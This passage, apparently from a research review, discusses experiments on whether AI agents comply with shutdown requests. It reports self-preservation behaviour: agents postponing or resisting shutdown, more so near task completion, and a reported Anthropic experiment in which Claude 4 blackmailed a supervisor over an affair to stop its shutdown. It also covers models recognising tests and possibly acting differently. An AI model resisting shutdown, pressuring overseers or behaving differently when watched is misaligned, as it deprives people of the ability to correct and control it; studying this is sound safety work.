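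These replies, though, make up 0.8 per cent of all tests on SWE-chat, 0.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 0.2 per cent on SWE-bench. Some are probably slips. Among the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat whose reasons could be labelled, 18.5 per cent accepted the request in words but chose "postpone".

The six wordings allow a rough test of this explanation. The agent learns from one of them that the requesting team has cancelled the task and will not use the agent's changes, which removes the value of finishing. This is like making a finished task worth 0 in the button example, which leaves the agent no reason to block the button. With the signature check in place, non-compliance was lowest under this wording on all three sets of recordings. The wordings also differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive.

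On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent for shutdown requests near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent for those near the end, as one would expect if agents tend to resist stopping when their work is nearly done. But on Terminal-Bench it fell from 4.0 to 1.9 per cent, mainly because Qwen was less likely to treat later requests as suspicious.

A better test would use the same clear, signed request to stop each time and vary the value of what would be lost by stopping. If resistance grows with the value of the unfinished task, the agent is weighing the task against the instruction, and its compliance on small jobs doesn't guarantee compliance on large ones. Telling the agent that a colleague will finish the job would also help show why it resists, because it should then stop if it cares only about the result but not if it wants to keep running for its own sake.

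The models' stated reasons can't replace such tests. A separate model sorted the replies by reason, and 52.1 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave none. Even a clearly stated reason may not describe what produced the behaviour.

### Tests that models can recognise

*ShutdownMod* measures only what an agent does after a request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Their tests also block the agents' commands, so nobody could see an agent disable anything. In Thornley's terms, the results are evidence about whether agents stop when asked, but not about whether they would try to prevent the request.

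The evidence on AI systems preventing shutdown comes from more contrived scenarios. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models in Anthropic's study used blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of runs. Like the agent with the reassuring progress report, a model that does this tries to influence the person who decides whether to shut it down.

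All these experiments give the model its goal in the prompt, so they do not test a model that acquired some other goal during training, the case that worries AI safety researchers most. Thorstad adds that the maths quiz involved no serious harm, so resistance there shows little about what a model would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. In the Google DeepMind runs that began with only a warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant cases. After an advance instruction to comply, there were fewer non-compliant cases, but it questioned the message in 89 per cent of them. Fangcun reported that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise its tests too. This could bias the results either way. A model may get round the shutdown because it takes it for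 a puzzle the testers want solved, or behave better than it would at work because it suspects a safety test.

Recordings of real work may reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to be a test. The two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the stop request appeared. SWE-chat scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of ordinary use. Because these scores come from outside judges, it is still unknown whether the tested models themselves suspected a test.
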